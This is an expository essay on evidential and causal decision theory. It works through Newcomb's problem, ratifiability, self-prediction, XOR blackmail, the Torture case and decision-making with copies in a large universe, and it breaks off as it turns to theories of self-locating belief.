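An undecided agent grows more confident of one-boxing until their credence in two-boxing falls to 0.028%. If it fell any further, two-boxing would be better and the credence would rise again, so the agent stays there. Skyrms described such an agent as almost sure about one-boxing but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent who starts more than 99.97% confident of two-boxing ends up certain of it.

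When the undecided agent stops deliberating, the two acts have equal EDT values, so EDT permits either, but CDT still forbids one-boxing. This kind of self-knowledge therefore doesn't make the theories agree.

Eells replied with a different model in which agents also feel some urgency to decide, and so avoid remaining undecided. Huttegger doubts that urgency by itself would lead agents to take two boxes instead of one. He also points out that a wish to decide quickly isn't part of EDT. If the model needs that wish, Eells has developed a new theory instead of reconciling the two old ones.

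In Skyrms's model, the gap depends on how sure the agent is of their choice. Huttegger's own proposal keeps Skyrms's rule for revising the credence in the act, but the gap keeps shrinking for as long as the agent reflects, because reflection reveals more about what they believe and want. Once the gap has closed, it doesn't reopen.

Suppose the gap starts at 90 points and halves with each round of reflection. For nine rounds the agent becomes more confident of one-boxing. After the tenth, the gap is about 0.09 points, and two-boxing is better by about £120. From then on, the agent becomes more confident of two-boxing and ends up certain of it.

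The agent in Skyrms's model stops deliberating when the acts have equal values. Huttegger asks why a rational person would stop there if the act is still evidence about the box, since they might learn something relevant by thinking further. Even if they did stop, the slightest further weakening of that evidence would make two-boxing better and restart deliberation.

Huttegger's result that the gap closes requires an agent who acts with what he calls integrity, meaning that their choice depends only on their credences, their utilities and a decision rule they accept. An agent doesn't meet this condition if they think the predictor knows more about how they decide than they could discover by reflection. Such an agent may rationally keep treating the choice as evidence and take one box.

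This condition is demanding in Newcomb's problem. Because the million is so much larger than the thousand, reflection has to remove nearly all of the evidence the choice provides, until the probability of the million differs by less than 0.1 percentage points between the two choices. Nothing in the story suggests that reflection would do this, and a predictor who works from a brain scan could easily detect influences that the agent can't. Huttegger's model shows that a follower of EDT could reason their way to two boxes, but it assumes that introspection will eventually match the predictor's knowledge.

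In reply to Lewis's complaint about idealised agents, Huttegger says he wants to compare the best versions of the two theories. CDT also idealises, since it asks agents to weigh every relevant causal relationship. But CDT recommends two-boxing whether or not the agent achieves self-knowledge, while EDT's recommendation depends on it. Howard Sobel made a related criticism of Eells's defence, that even where it yields the right act, it doesn't do so for the right reasons.

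Some supporters of EDT wouldn't want the defence to succeed. Ahmed, for example, thinks one-boxing is correct, and the argument that one-boxers get better results couldn't support EDT if EDT recommended taking both boxes.

### Choosing an act that is still best once chosen

Jeffrey tried another way to make his theory recommend two-boxing. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he proposed that agents should make only ratifiable decisions. A decision is ratifiable if the act would still look best to someone who had finally decided on it.

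Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, turned this into an exact definition. The agent supposes that they will do A and revises their credences in the background states accordingly. They then use those credences to evaluate every act:

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × V(B & K)

An option A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B. U(A | A) is A's EDT value.

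In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the only ratifiable act, because its expected value is 1,000 higher than that of one-boxing whichever act the agent has decided on.

The definition depends on a causal judgement, because the agent must first identify the states that the act can't influence. Skyrms remarked that an agent who has done this could find the right act more simply by using CDT. James Joyce argued that the motive for requiring ratifiability is causal, so the resulting theory isn't purely evidential. Jeffrey later conceded that ratifiability doesn't make EDT agree with CDT in every case.

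Two of Skyrms's examples show what can go wrong. In each, a demon has predicted the agent's act, and the agent is certain that the prediction is correct. The nice demon rewards the agent for doing what he predicted, and the mean demon punishes the agent for it:

| | Nice demon predicted the first act | Nice demon predicted the second act | Mean demon predicted the first act | Mean demon predicted the second act |
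|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 1 | 0 | −50 | 0 |
| Second act | 0 | 2 | 0 | −100 |

With the nice demon, both acts are ratifiable, since an agent who has settled on either would do worse by switching. EDT recommends the second act, which is worth 2, over the first, which is worth 1. But if the agent starts out 90% confident of choosing the first act, CDT recommends the first, because its expected value is 0.9 and the second's is 0.2.

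Skyrms uses this case to prove that no coherent and continuous model of deliberation can make EDT and CDT agree from every starting point. The agent begins with zero credence that the demon is wrong. If that credence later rose, a bettor could exploit the agent by getting them to promise, for nothing, to pay $1 if the demon was wrong, and then charging them to cancel the promise. The credence must therefore stay at zero, so the EDT values remain 1 and 2. An agent who ends up certain of the first act will have CDT values of 1 and 0, so the theories still disagree.

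The proof also limits Huttegger's model. If the agent in Newcomb's problem is certain that the predictor is right, closing the gap would require raising a credence from zero. Skyrms leaves Eells's side one reply, that their special kind of rational agent could never start with such credences.

With the mean demon, no act is ratifiable. An agent who settles on the first act expects to lose 50, one who settles on the second expects to lose 100, and either would expect to lose nothing by switching to the other act. The best-known case of this kind is Death in Damascus. A man knows that Death, who is good at predicting where he will be, has an appointment with him at midnight. Whether he decides to stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, he then has reason to think he would be safer in the other city.

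The man could toss a coin. If Death can't predict how it will land, letting the coin decide is ratifiable, because neither city then looks safer. Skyrms warns against relying on this, since tossing the coin might itself make the agent worse off, or the demon might predict the toss too. He suggests that an agent who sees that no act is ratifiable may as well choose by current expected utility and accept the regret. Gallow and Barnett have since proposed comparing how far each act falls short of being ratifiable. Against the mean demon, the first act falls short by 50 and the second by 100, so by this measure the agent should choose the first.

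EDT without the ratifiability requirement has no difficulty here, because the first act is worth −50 and the second −100, and those values don't change as the agent becomes more confident of choosing either. A follower of EDT who adopts the requirement to get two-boxing in Newcomb's problem creates a difficulty that the original theory didn't have.

### Acts the agent is sure not to do

Jeffrey's rule can also fail because an agent knows too much about their own choice. Skyrms considers agents who know that they will maximise expected utility as CDT defines it, and who know how they would break a tie. He proves that they must already be certain of doing something ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent is already sure that they will take two boxes. P(one-boxing) is then zero, so calculating P(K | one-boxing) would require dividing by zero. One-boxing therefore has no EDT value, and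 EDT can't compare it with two-boxing.

The problem is worse for an agent that can predict itself perfectly. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that a sufficiently accurate description of an agent and its environment gives probability zero to every act the agent won't perform. EDT can then evaluate only the act the agent will perform.

The usual answer is that nobody should be completely certain of what they will do. A cosmic ray might strike the agent's brain and change the choice, for instance, so each act should have at least a tiny probability. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) shows that this answer creates a new problem. In its example, an agent must choose between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice, and if she learns that this has happened, she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up.

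Suppose that Eve, who follows EDT, is sure that she will take the $100 only if a cosmic ray hits her. Conditional on taking it, she expects to gain $100 and pay $1,000, a net loss of $900. Taking $1 is worth almost exactly $1, so she takes $1. Her belief about herself is then true, and it stays true as long as she acts on it. A follower of CDT who heard the same thing about himself would dismiss it and take the $100, which would prove it false.

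Eve's mistake depends on the share of her credence in taking the $100 that comes from cosmic rays, not on how rare cosmic rays are. If that share is s, taking the $100 is worth 100 − 1,000s dollars, which is more than $1 when s is below 9.9%. So if she thinks the chance of a cosmic ray is one in a million, EDT recommends taking the $100 only if she thinks the chance that she will take it deliberately is at least about nine in a million. Below that, EDT recommends against taking it because of the unusual worlds in which she takes it by accident.

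Accidents don't always distort EDT's advice. When Demski's robots smoke only at random, smoking is no evidence of which kind they are, so EDT recommends whatever each kind enjoys. Eve's accidents do distort the advice, because they are bad news in themselves.

A defender could reply that Eve should evaluate the decision to take the $100, rather than the outcome of ending up with it. If the ray acts only after she has decided, her decision isn't evidence of a ray. But she may be just as certain that she won't decide to take the $100. The decision then has probability zero, and the original difficulty returns. If the ray can change the decision itself, the reply fails altogether.

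Demski found that his arguments that EDT and CDT coincide all relied on giving every act a probability above zero. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, a later post whose main proposal he no longer endorses, he describes a case in which acting at random can't guarantee this. A perfect predictor shows the agent a full transparent box only if the agent will leave the smaller prize beside it. An agent who sees the full box, and trusts their eyes and the predictor, must be certain that they won't take both the box and the prize. The EDT value of taking both is then undefined, however often the agent acts at random. Demski suggests that the agent should allow for being a simulation inside the predictor, because seeing a full box would then no longer settle what they will do.

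### Credences about one's own acts

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn would object to these calculations because they deny that deliberating agents should assign probabilities to their own options. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz examines two of their arguments.

One argument starts from the connection many theorists draw between a person's credence and the odds at which they would bet. Suppose someone offers a diner £10 if she orders the soup, in return for a £1 stake. If she doesn't mind soup, she can accept the bet and order it, making a £9 profit. Her willingness to bet depends on how much she values the £9 and how much she likes soup, so it doesn't measure how likely she was to order it.

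The other argument is that credences about one's own options have no use. The diner chooses by comparing the options, and a 70% credence that she will have the soup is no reason for or against having it. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi says this is the central point of his view and Spohn's. Without further assumptions, they don't claim that such credences are contradictory.

But EDT does use credences about acts, since Jeffrey's rule divides by P(A). If Levi and Spohn are right, an agent who is still deciding can't use the rule as Jeffrey stated it. Skyrms's and Huttegger's models, which track a changing credence in two-boxing, would also fail to describe rational deliberation.

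Joyce replied that the betting argument rests on confusing credences with a way of measuring them. Offering a bet on an act can change how likely the act is, much as a thermometer can slightly warm or cool the liquid it measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his view that agents who regard themselves as free needn't match their beliefs about their own acts to their earlier evidence, because a decision to act is new evidence about what they will do. On this view, Eve could set aside her record of taking $1, decide to take the $100, and believe that she will.

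Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) is the fullest attack on Levi's slogan. Hájek rejects arguments for it based on agency, betting, decision theory and the supposed emptiness of credences about one's own choices, and he suggests several theoretical uses for such credences. In Vavova's summary, he argues that the slogan conflicts with mainstream epistemology and has absurd consequences. It does seem odd that a diner who has ordered soup on nine of her last ten visits should lose all opinion about tonight's order when she opens the menu.

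In this continuing dispute, Liu and Price defend a version of the slogan by appealing to the "transparency" of first-person thought. People who ask themselves whether they believe it will rain normally answer by thinking about the weather, not their own minds. Similarly, the diner who asks herself what she will order may find that she is simply deciding what to order.

A follower of EDT could accept Levi's view by treating conditional credences as basic instead of defining them as ratios. The diner could then have a view about what to expect if she ordered the soup, even if she had no credence about whether she would. This approach would also give values to acts with a probability of zero. But Jeffrey's ratio would no longer fix those values, and the agent would need some other reason to think that the million is more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing. The predictor's record with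 other people could provide that reason, as long as the agent has no reason to think their own case is different.

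## Paying to avoid or change information

An agent who treats a choice as evidence may be willing to pay for the evidence it would give. Lewis complained that this amounts to managing the news, and that evidential decision theory (EDT) "commends the ostrich as rational", since ostriches supposedly hide their heads in the sand to avoid seeing danger. He thought that a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem gives up £1,000 for a good sign about a box whose contents the choice can't change.

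According to Isaacs and Levinstein, Ahmed points out that every standard decision theory recommends acting like an ostrich in some senses of the phrase, and that in other senses not even EDT does. He prefers to reserve the phrase for theories that would recommend tampering directly with one's own beliefs, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic.

EDT does not recommend taking a pill that would make a patient certain she is well without improving her health. Suppose she now thinks there is a 30% chance that she is ill. EDT evaluates the pill using her current credences, and her credence that she is ill, conditional on taking it, is still 30%, because people who take the pill are no healthier than people who don't. For the same reason, leaving a test result unopened is not evidence that she is well. If the illness is treatable, EDT recommends opening the result.

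A follower of EDT therefore can't obtain good news just by coming to believe it. The act has to be a real sign that something good is true, as one-boxing is a sign that the box contains the million. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this and don't want to argue about the definition of "ostrich-like". They object that EDT sometimes recommends paying for a good sign when the payment achieves nothing else.

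### The value of free information

Most people assume that it is better to look before choosing if looking is free. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, provided that the agent will revise their credences correctly and then choose the best act.

Ahmed's example of the two racehorses shows how the theorem works. Without further information, the bettor should back Red Cadeaux, which is worth 6. Now suppose she can find out the winner before she bets. There is a 75% chance she will learn that Red Cadeaux will win, back it and gain 8, and a 25% chance she will learn that Dunaden will win, back it and gain 10. Betting after finding out is worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 10 = 8.5. If the information had been useless, she could still have backed Red Cadeaux and been no worse off.

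For the general case, let E stand for each thing that the agent might observe:

Choosing now: the highest value, among the acts A, of Σ P(E) × V(A & E)

Looking first: Σ P(E) × (the highest value, among the acts A, of V(A & E))

Someone who looks before choosing can pick the best act for each E, instead of having to do the same thing whichever E is true. Looking first can't have a lower expected utility than choosing now, because an agent who looks can always do what they would have done without looking.

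Both lines use the weights P(E), but under EDT the first line should use P(E | A), because the act may be evidence about what the agent would observe. If it is, choosing now can be worth more than looking first.

The theorem also assumes that information affects the outcome only by affecting the agent's choice. Knowledge can harm anyone if other people react to it. A shopkeeper may prefer not to know the combination of his own safe, because robbers have little reason to threaten someone who can't open it. EDT and causal decision theory (CDT) both recommend ignorance here, because it helps deter robbers. But EDT also recommends ignorance in some cases where everyone else has already acted.

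### Looking into Newcomb's box

Suppose the demon in Newcomb's problem offers to show the agent what is in the opaque box before they choose. The demon filled it last night, and the agent is 95% confident that she correctly predicted their final choice, whether or not they look.

A follower of EDT who looks will take both boxes, because their choice no longer gives them evidence about the contents. Looking is therefore a sign that the demon predicted two-boxing and left the opaque box empty, so it has the same EDT value as two-boxing, 51,000. A follower of EDT who doesn't look will take one box, which is worth 950,000.

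Under EDT, the agent should therefore not look. If the demon charges for keeping the box closed, the agent should pay up to £899,000. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* includes an exercise in which students show that a follower of EDT would pay £500. Under CDT, the offer to look is worth nothing, since the agent will take both boxes whether or not they look and whatever they see.

*Functional Decision Theory* treats information as a tool, which an agent who expects to hear lies can disregard. The paper describes it as alarming that followers of EDT can expect to suffer from learning more about their surroundings. It applies this argument to the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, in which a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in them, even though that information would not be misleading.

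But they also concede that this argument depends on another one, and that they would probably endorse blinding oneself if it were an important way of getting more utility. A defender of EDT can use this concession. People who pay the demon £500 and then take one box usually leave with £999,500, while people who look usually leave with £1,000. Anyone who already thinks these results show that one-boxing is rational has no reason to count the fee against EDT.

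That defence isn't always available. In Wells's game with a coin and a light, followers of EDT pay $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and end up poorer than people who look, although both groups have the same chance of a cheque.

Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a similar offer called Optional Newcomb, in which the agent can pay $1 to keep the contents of the box hidden. They don't think it is the most serious problem for EDT. The agent foresees that looking would lead them to make a choice they now consider worse, so they pay to prevent it. The agent would rather commit to taking one box and then look for free, but the example rules that out. Paying to control one's future choices isn't obviously foolish, and people do something similar when they give their car keys to a friend before a party.

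### A letter about termites

A stronger objection would involve an agent who pays for good news when there is no later choice to control. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* introduced such a case in 2015 as "Evidential Blackmail", now better known as XOR blackmail. In logic, XOR means "one or the other but not both".

In the usual version, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor, who is never wrong, finds out whether the rumour is true. He also predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he sent her a certain letter. He sends it only if exactly one of these is true:

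1. There are no termites, and she will pay.
2. There are termites, and she won't pay.

In the letter, he explains this procedure and asks for the money. The homeowner receives the letter and knows that everything in it is true.

Given that she pays, she can be certain she has no termites, so paying has a value of −1,000. Given that she refuses, she can be certain she has them, so refusing has a value of −1,000,000. Under EDT, she should therefore pay, even though paying has no effect on whether she has termites.

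Suppose that 1% of houses like hers have termites. Whether she is someone who would pay makes no difference to that figure, but it does make a difference to when she gets the letter:

| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 |
| She would refuse | No letter, she loses nothing | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000,000 |

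A policy of paying costs an average of $10,990 (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000), while a policy of refusing costs an average of $10,000 (0.01 × $1,000,000). People who would pay have termites just as often as people who wouldn't, but they lose another $990 on average to the predictor and receive the letter 99 times as often. *Functional Decision Theory* concludes that a competent predictor could reliably extract money from followers of EDT by sending them well-chosen good news.

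The original version uses more extreme sums. An artificial agent that trades shares assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher who can predict its behaviour asks for $100 million. On average, a policy of refusing costs the agent $600,000 and a policy of paying costs it $100.2 million.

If the homeowner considers the question before the predictor does anything, EDT recommends refusing, because neither policy is evidence about termites and refusing is cheaper. Once she has read the letter, EDT recommends paying. If she foresaw that she would pay on reading it, EDT would recommend spending up to $990 to have her post destroyed unread, because the predictor would then expect no payment.

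Her choice is correlated with the termites only because of how the predictor selects who gets the letter. Suppose a college admits only students who are good at either sport or mathematics, but not both. Among its students, being bad at sport is perfect evidence of being good at mathematics, even if the two talents are unrelated in the wider population. Similarly, everyone who receives the letter either has no termites and pays, or has termites and refuses.

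Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call this correlation spurious and think the case is fatal to EDT. In the journal version, Levinstein and Soares (2020) present functional decision theory as an answer to counterexamples to both EDT and CDT. Under functional decision theory, as under CDT, the homeowner should refuse.

A defender of EDT can reply that the homeowner's beliefs are correct, because paying after receiving the letter does show that the house has no termites. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Ahmed defends one-boxing by comparing people who have the same information when they choose, and the same comparison favours paying here. Soares and Levinstein themselves expect some readers to feel tempted to pay.

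But the comparison is a misleading guide to what paying achieves. It includes 99% of the people who would pay and only 1% of those who would refuse. The other refusers have no termites and never hear from the predictor. Payers in the comparison do better because the predictor contacts them only when their houses have no termites.

Gallow distinguishes two kinds of evidence that an act can provide about things outside the agent's control. It can indicate that the world is good, or that the act can make the world better. He thinks only the second kind counts in favour of the act. For example, reaching for an antidote may be evidence that one has swallowed poison, which is bad news but also a reason to think the antidote would help. The homeowner's payment provides only the first kind of evidence, since it indicates that the house has no termites, in which case paying $1,000 is a pure loss.

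### Self-knowledge and the letter

In the smoking lesion problem, a follower of EDT can smoke because they already feel the desire to, so smoking gives them no further evidence of the lesion. *Functional Decision Theory* claims that this defence doesn't help the homeowner, because she would pay even with perfect self-knowledge.

The claim is correct if she is certain that the predictor is never wrong. She must then give no credence to refusing and having a sound house, however much she knows about her own desires. No fact about her mind can screen off a connection she regards as certain, unless it leaves her certain of what she will do.

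The conclusion that EDT recommends paying is less certain if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. He must be relying on some evidence about her, such as her character or past decisions. If she knew everything that connects his prediction with her choice, she would learn nothing more from her choice about what he had predicted or about termites. EDT would then recommend refusing.

Eells used this argument for taking both boxes, and it needs an equally strong assumption about self-knowledge here. EDT recommends paying whenever doing so lowers the probability of termites by more than 0.1 percentage points, so self-knowledge would have to remove almost all of the evidence. A follower of EDT who takes one box because the predictor knows things about them that introspection can't reveal should expect the predictor to know such things about the homeowner too.

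The homeowner would also refuse if she were already certain she would refuse, since paying would then have a probability of zero and EDT couldn't evaluate it. *Functional Decision Theory* cites James Joyce's objection to defending EDT this way. The objection is that a theory can hardly be the correct account of rational choice if it gives good advice only to agents who are already convinced they will do the right thing.

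### John and the red light

Isaacs and Levinstein wanted a case that doesn't need an extraordinary predictor. In their example, Torture, an organisation has abducted a man named John. His captors have privately tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, they will eventually release him unharmed, and if tails, they will torture him.

Before he learns his fate, John sits in a cell for two rounds, and a light flashes in each round. If the coin landed heads, the light is green with 90% probability and red with 10% probability. If it landed tails, the probabilities are reversed. John has a decision to make only when the light is red. His captors then offer to rig the device for $1 so that any later light will be red. They erase his memory after each round.

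John is certain that he will make the same decision whenever he sees a red light. He sees one now and doesn't know whether this is the first or second round. He cares a little about money and much more about avoiding torture.

If John doesn't pay, his credence that the coin landed tails should be 0.9, since neither light is rigged. If he does pay, the two lights must be either red and red or green and red. In the first case, he would have paid after the first light, so the second was bound to be red and is no evidence either way, which leaves the chance of torture at 0.9. In the second case, the green and red lights cancel out, and the chance is 0.5. John can't tell which case he is in, so his overall credence in torture should be between 0.5 and 0.9.

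John's credence in torture is therefore lower if he pays, and EDT recommends paying if torture is bad enough. But the captors have already tossed the coin, and nothing John does to the lights will change how it landed. Unlike the agent who avoids looking into Newcomb's box, he has no later decision that the information could affect, so his dollar buys only weaker evidence of torture.

### What a red light can show

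The calculation depends on how John should reason from self-locating evidence, which is evidence about who, where or when he is. Some philosophers accept what Titelbaum calls the Relevance Limiting Thesis, the view that self-locating evidence should not affect one's credences about what the world is like.

According to this thesis, John learns from the light only that he sees red at least once, which rules out two green lights. The probability of seeing red at least once is 0.59 whether or not he pays, because a rigged light appears only after a red one. The probability that he both sees red at least once and faces torture is 0.495 either way. His credence in torture is therefore 0.495 / 0.59, or about 0.84, whether or not he pays, so EDT recommends that he keep his money.

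Isaacs and Levinstein admit that the thesis would defeat their argument, but most philosophers who work on the subject reject it, partly because it has an odd consequence. Suppose the captors replaced each green flash with the sequence green, green, red and each red flash with green, red, red. John would be sure to see both colours at some point, so the thesis implies that he would learn nothing about the coin from the flashes. Yet red flashes would still be more common after tails.

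Isaacs and Levinstein also use an idea of Titelbaum's to change the example so that the thesis makes no difference. A second fair coin decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the other way round. John then never has the same experience twice. If he sees a dim red light, he can rule out every world in which he never sees one. They say that every major view of self-locating belief supports the resulting calculation, because John has the same number of experiences however the coins land.

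One can picture the possibilities as 2,000 equally likely cases, in half of which the first coin landed tails:

| | Sees dim red and faces torture | Sees dim red and goes free | Credence in torture on seeing dim red |
|---|---|---|---|
| John never pays | 900 | 100 | 900 / 1,000 = 0.9 |
| John always pays | 945 | 145 | 945 / 1,090 ≈ 0.867 |

Paying adds 45 cases to each of the first two columns. It makes a difference only when the first light is red and the second would otherwise have been green. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.1 after tails and 0.1 × 0.9 after heads, or 9% either way. Out of 1,000 cases of each kind, 90 gain an extra red light, and half of those lights are dim. The extra lights are equally common whether or not John faces torture, so they weaken the evidence that a red light provides.

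The difference between 0.9 and 0.867 is about 3.3 percentage points. John can pay at most $2 in total, so EDT recommends paying if torture would be worse for him than losing about $61.

Some philosophers think that losing one's memory is itself a failure of rationality. Isaacs and Levinstein suggest that these philosophers replace the second round with a twin. Both twins are sure that they will make the same choice.

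### Evidence of an earlier payment

Paying a dollar now weakens the bad news only by indicating that John also paid in the other round, in which case the captors may have rigged the light in front of him. The payment itself can't affect that light. If this is the first round, it can only affect a light he hasn't yet seen, and if this is the second, there is no later light for it to affect.

Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that can predict migraines and warns its customers the day before. For an extra fee, it will also send false warnings at random, so that each warning is less alarming. EDT doesn't recommend paying the fee, because the customer will have just as many migraines either way. But a customer who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that they had paid the fee. In effect, EDT recommends that John pay now because paying is evidence that he paid before.

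They mention that if the lights can be bright or dim, John has more complicated options, such as paying only when a red light is bright. They claim, without giving the calculation, that he would still prefer to pay whenever he sees a red light. Their figures don't support this. If John planned to pay only for bright red lights, his credence in torture on seeing a dim one would still be 0.867, because only an earlier payment could have rigged it. He would also save the dollar he would otherwise pay on seeing the dim light. The example therefore still needs the assumption that John decides the same way about every red light.

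He doesn't have to be certain of this. If paying now makes it only 1 percentage point more likely that he would have paid in the other round, his credence in torture still falls by at least 0.03 percentage points. That reduction is worth $2 to anyone who would pay $7,000 to escape torture.

The tickle defence has the same difficulty here as with an infallible predictor. Whether a red light might be rigged depends on what John chose earlier, not on what he felt like doing. If he is certain that he always makes the same choice, no desire can screen off his present choice from his past one. If he is only nearly certain, knowing his own mind very thoroughly might screen it off, but that knowledge would have to include how his deliberation would end.

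The example also turns the argument from better results against EDT. Half the people in John's position face torture whether they pay or not, and those who pay also lose money. Isaacs and Levinstein give a parallel to Ahmed and Price's argument, in which everyone can see that people who don't pay do better on average.

Ahmed could answer that the comparison should include only people with the same evidence as John. This favours paying in the version with bright and dim lights, where 86.7% of payers who see a dim red light face torture, compared with 90% of non-payers who see one. But the payers' figure is lower only because their payments added 90 people to the group, half of whom were going to go free anyway. The group of people who receive the termite letter has the same defect. Comparing people with the same evidence is a poor test of a choice if the choice affects or indicates who gets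 the evidence.

### Ratifiability and advance plans

A follower of EDT could avoid both payments by choosing only ratifiable acts, which still look best to someone who has decided on them. *Functional Decision Theory* denies that this would help the homeowner, because she would pay even if she knew that she was going to pay. But it does help by Skyrms's definition, because only refusing is ratifiable. Once she has decided to pay, she should be certain that she has no termites, so refusing would look better by $1,000. If she has instead decided to refuse, she should be certain that she has termites, and paying would only add $1,000 to her losses.

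The same reasoning applies to John. If he has decided to pay, his credence in torture is 0.867, but he would still do better to keep the dollar, since paying doesn't change how the coin landed. If he has decided not to pay, paying would only cost him money. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the requirement would probably change EDT's advice, but they reject it because it sometimes forbids every available act.

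For many supporters of EDT, a greater cost would be having to give up one-boxing, which isn't ratifiable.

An agent could also follow the plan that would have looked best before the evidence arrived. Before the first light, John's chance of torture is 50% whatever he plans to do about red lights, and a plan to pay for them costs him an average of $1.09, so his best plan is never to pay. The homeowner's best plan is to refuse, and the best plan in Newcomb's problem, if the agent makes it before the prediction, is to take one box.

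As Isaacs and Levinstein describe it, Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory is roughly that people should do whatever they would have wanted, at the beginning of their lives, to bind themselves to do. An agent who follows it must sometimes act against their present evidence. If both boxes are transparent and full, for example, the best plan may require the agent to leave behind £1,000 that they can see.

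*Naturalized induction*, an online post by a defender of EDT, argues that the theory already leads to plans of this kind because it "recommends immediate self-modification to updatelessness". An updateless agent keeps to the plan that looked best before it learned anything new. If the homeowner had become such an agent before the rumour about termites began, she would refuse to pay the predictor, and EDT would have recommended the change.

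This doesn't help someone who first considers the question after receiving the letter. Becoming someone who refuses would now be conclusive evidence of termites, so according to EDT she shouldn't do it. John is in a similar position once he has seen a red light. Resolving never to pay would raise his credence in torture from 0.867 to 0.9, so under EDT he shouldn't resolve to do so.

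## Copies of the agent in a large universe

If the universe is large enough, it may contain many people who think just as the agent does and face the same choice. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent's choice is then evidence about what all of them do. Carlsmith's deterministic twins were an example with only two people, each concerned with their own sentence. Much more is at stake for an agent who also cares about what happens to the copies, because a single choice can then indicate millions of good or bad results.

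Extra copies of an agent change V(A & K), the value of the act in a background state, but not the ratio by which EDT reweights that state. Suppose an agent thinks they are equally likely to be the only person of their kind or one of ten, all certain to choose alike. Each can accept a bet that wins $1 if there are ten of them and loses $5 if there is one. For an agent who cares about the group's total winnings, the bet has an EDT value of 0.5 × 10 × $1 − 0.5 × $5 = $2.50. For an agent who cares only about their own money, it is worth 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $5 = −$2. Causal decision theory (CDT) gives −$2 for both agents, because one person's bet doesn't cause the others to bet.

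The larger universe counts for more here because it contains ten correlated bets, not because the agent thinks it more probable. One might also argue that it is more probable, since it contains more people in the agent's position. An agent who accepts both ideas can make very strange bets.

### The calculator bet

The computer scientist Paul Christiano described such a bet in 2021. He has 50% credence in a mathematical statement, X, that he can't check himself. His calculator is correct 99% of the time, and it returns "true" for X. Someone offers him a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false. An agent with no copies would value the bet at 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01 and decline.

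Christiano then supposes that N copies of him, scattered across a huge universe, face the same problem with their own calculators, and that he cares equally about everyone's winnings. X is true for all of them or false for all of them, but each calculator goes wrong independently. Only the copies who see "true" take the bet:

| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Copies who see "true" | 0.99N | 0.01N |
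| Result of each bet | +$1 | −$1,000 |
| Total if they all bet | +$0.99N | −$10N |

If Christiano updates on the calculator's answer and then applies EDT, betting is worth 0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N, or about +$0.88 for each of the N copies, so he bets. If he keeps his original 50% credence, betting is worth 0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N, or about −$4.50 per copy, so he declines.

Christiano thinks the bet is clearly bad, and that an agent who accepts it has counted the calculator's answer twice. The agent first uses the answer to raise its credence in X from 50% to 99%. It then counts the answer again when it sums over its copies, because 99 times as many copies see "true" if X is true as if X is false. As a result, an EDT agent bets as if X were 99.99% likely.

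He proposes keeping the sum and giving up the updating. Anyone who cares about the total and regards the copies' choices as correlated has to add up their results, so dropping the sum would mean dropping EDT. He finds the usual arguments for updating less compelling, because they are mostly about how to bet, which is what EDT is supposed to determine. With a 50% credence and a sum over copies, the bet is acceptable if the possible loss is below $99, which matches the odds that a 99% reliable calculator seems to justify.

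One commenter defended the bet, arguing that the second count is real because many more copies will be betting alongside the agent if X is true, and that EDT is right to value this. The commenter compared this with a version in which every copy bets on whatever its calculator says. In that version, 99% of the copies win and 1% lose whether or not X is true, and EDT declines even after updating. In the original version, the copies who see "false" don't bet, which removes the losers from the world where X is true and the winners from the world where X is false.

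This explains where the 88 cents come from, but it doesn't make the bet a good one. Copies who accepted such bets on many different statements would lose an average of about $9 a bet. Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison, arguing that an agent who cares about all the copies should also count those who see "false" if they would reason the same way about a mirror-image bet. The advantage of betting then disappears.

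What the agent learns from the calculator's answer also matters. With so many copies, some calculators will say "true" whether or not X is true. The agent learns only that they are one of the people who saw "true", which is self-locating evidence. Under the Relevance Limiting Thesis, by which John would have kept his dollar in the Torture case, that evidence leaves the agent's credence in X at 50%.

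### Sleeping Beauty and the rules for self-locating belief

Philosophers usually discuss self-locating evidence through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell what day it is. "Halfers" think her credence in heads should still be 1/2, because she was certain to wake at least once. "Thirders" think it should be 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads.

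*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) connects these answers with two general rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist in their "reference class", such as all of Beauty's wakings. Having more observers then doesn't make a world more probable, so Beauty is a halfer. Under the self-indication assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers who might exist. Worlds with more such observers then become more probable, so Beauty is a thirder.

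The choice of reference class matters too. DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, distinguishes a version of self-sampling with a wide class, which includes every observer, from one with a minimal class, which includes only observers with exactly the same evidence:

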